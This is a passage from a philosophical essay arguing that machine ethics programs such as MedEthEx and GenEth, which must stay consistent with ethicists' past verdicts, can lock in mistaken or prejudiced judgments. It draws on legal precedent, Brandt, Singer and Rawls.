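The most obvious objection is that some verdicts will be wrong. If each has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is a 66% chance that all four MedEthEx verdicts are right. For 20 verdicts, the chance is 12%, so a strict coverage constraint would probably require every later principle to reproduce at least one mistake. Conflicts between verdicts will expose some errors, but not a wrong verdict that is consistent with the others.

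A mistaken verdict also forces verdicts in other cases, but those may still be right. If accepting the religious refusal was wrong because the risk of death was so high, accepting refusals with less at stake may still be right. The most worrying errors are those that force other wrong verdicts.

A verdict can influence more than the cases it forces. *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (Capps, 2026) argues that to respect a precedent, judges must treat its holding as true for the purposes of the case and update their other beliefs accordingly. Suppose an ethicist thinks autonomy is equally likely to be nearly decisive or just one duty among several. The first view implies accepting the religious refusal, and the second gives that verdict a 25% chance of being right. Assuming the verdict is right raises the probability of the first view from 50% to 80%. This could change the ethicist's opinion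 about many free cases, and if the verdict was wrong, all of those changes rest on a mistake.

People may also stop looking for errors. *The Path Dependence of the Law* suggests that precedent can discourage judges from noticing changed conditions, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case doesn't have to justify the decision again. Staff who get the same answer from a program every day have even less reason to ask whether it is still right.

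A deeper objection is that the verdicts may be prejudices. Richard Brandt argued that making our moral convictions consistent does not make them credible if they weren't credible to begin with, and that we might only be rearranging our prejudices. Peter Singer suggested that many confident moral judgments are left over from discarded religious systems, or from customs that once helped a group survive, and thought it might be better to start from more basic moral principles.

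Anderson and colleagues say that respect for autonomy reflects a recent shift in medicine away from paternalism, in which the doctor largely decided what was best for the patient. Ethicists who trained a program before that shift, for example, might have confidently said that a doctor should keep pressing the religious patient to take the antibiotic. Under a strict coverage constraint, every later principle would have to be consistent with that verdict.

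Rawls's defenders can reply that reflective equilibrium lets people revise even their firm convictions. This is a good defence of Rawls, but it doesn't extend to the coverage constraint, which allows no such revision. It would apply to a program like MedEthEx only if the program had a procedure for withdrawing verdicts.

Singer responds to this too, arguing that if people may revise any judgment, reflective equilibrium avoids being conservative but is no longer a distinctive method. That seems too strong, because a judgment can count as evidence and still be open to revision. A panel could require a specific reason for withdrawing a verdict, such as a factual error, an influence the ethicist would disown, or a principle with strong support from other cases.

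However, being allowed to revise verdicts is not enough if nothing prompts anyone to do so. Verdicts that share a prejudice tend to be consistent with one another. A case base full of paternalistic verdicts might never produce a contradiction, in which case GenEth would never prompt the ethicist to reconsider them. The challenge would have to come from outside the case base, for example from patients who think the doctors should have left them alone.
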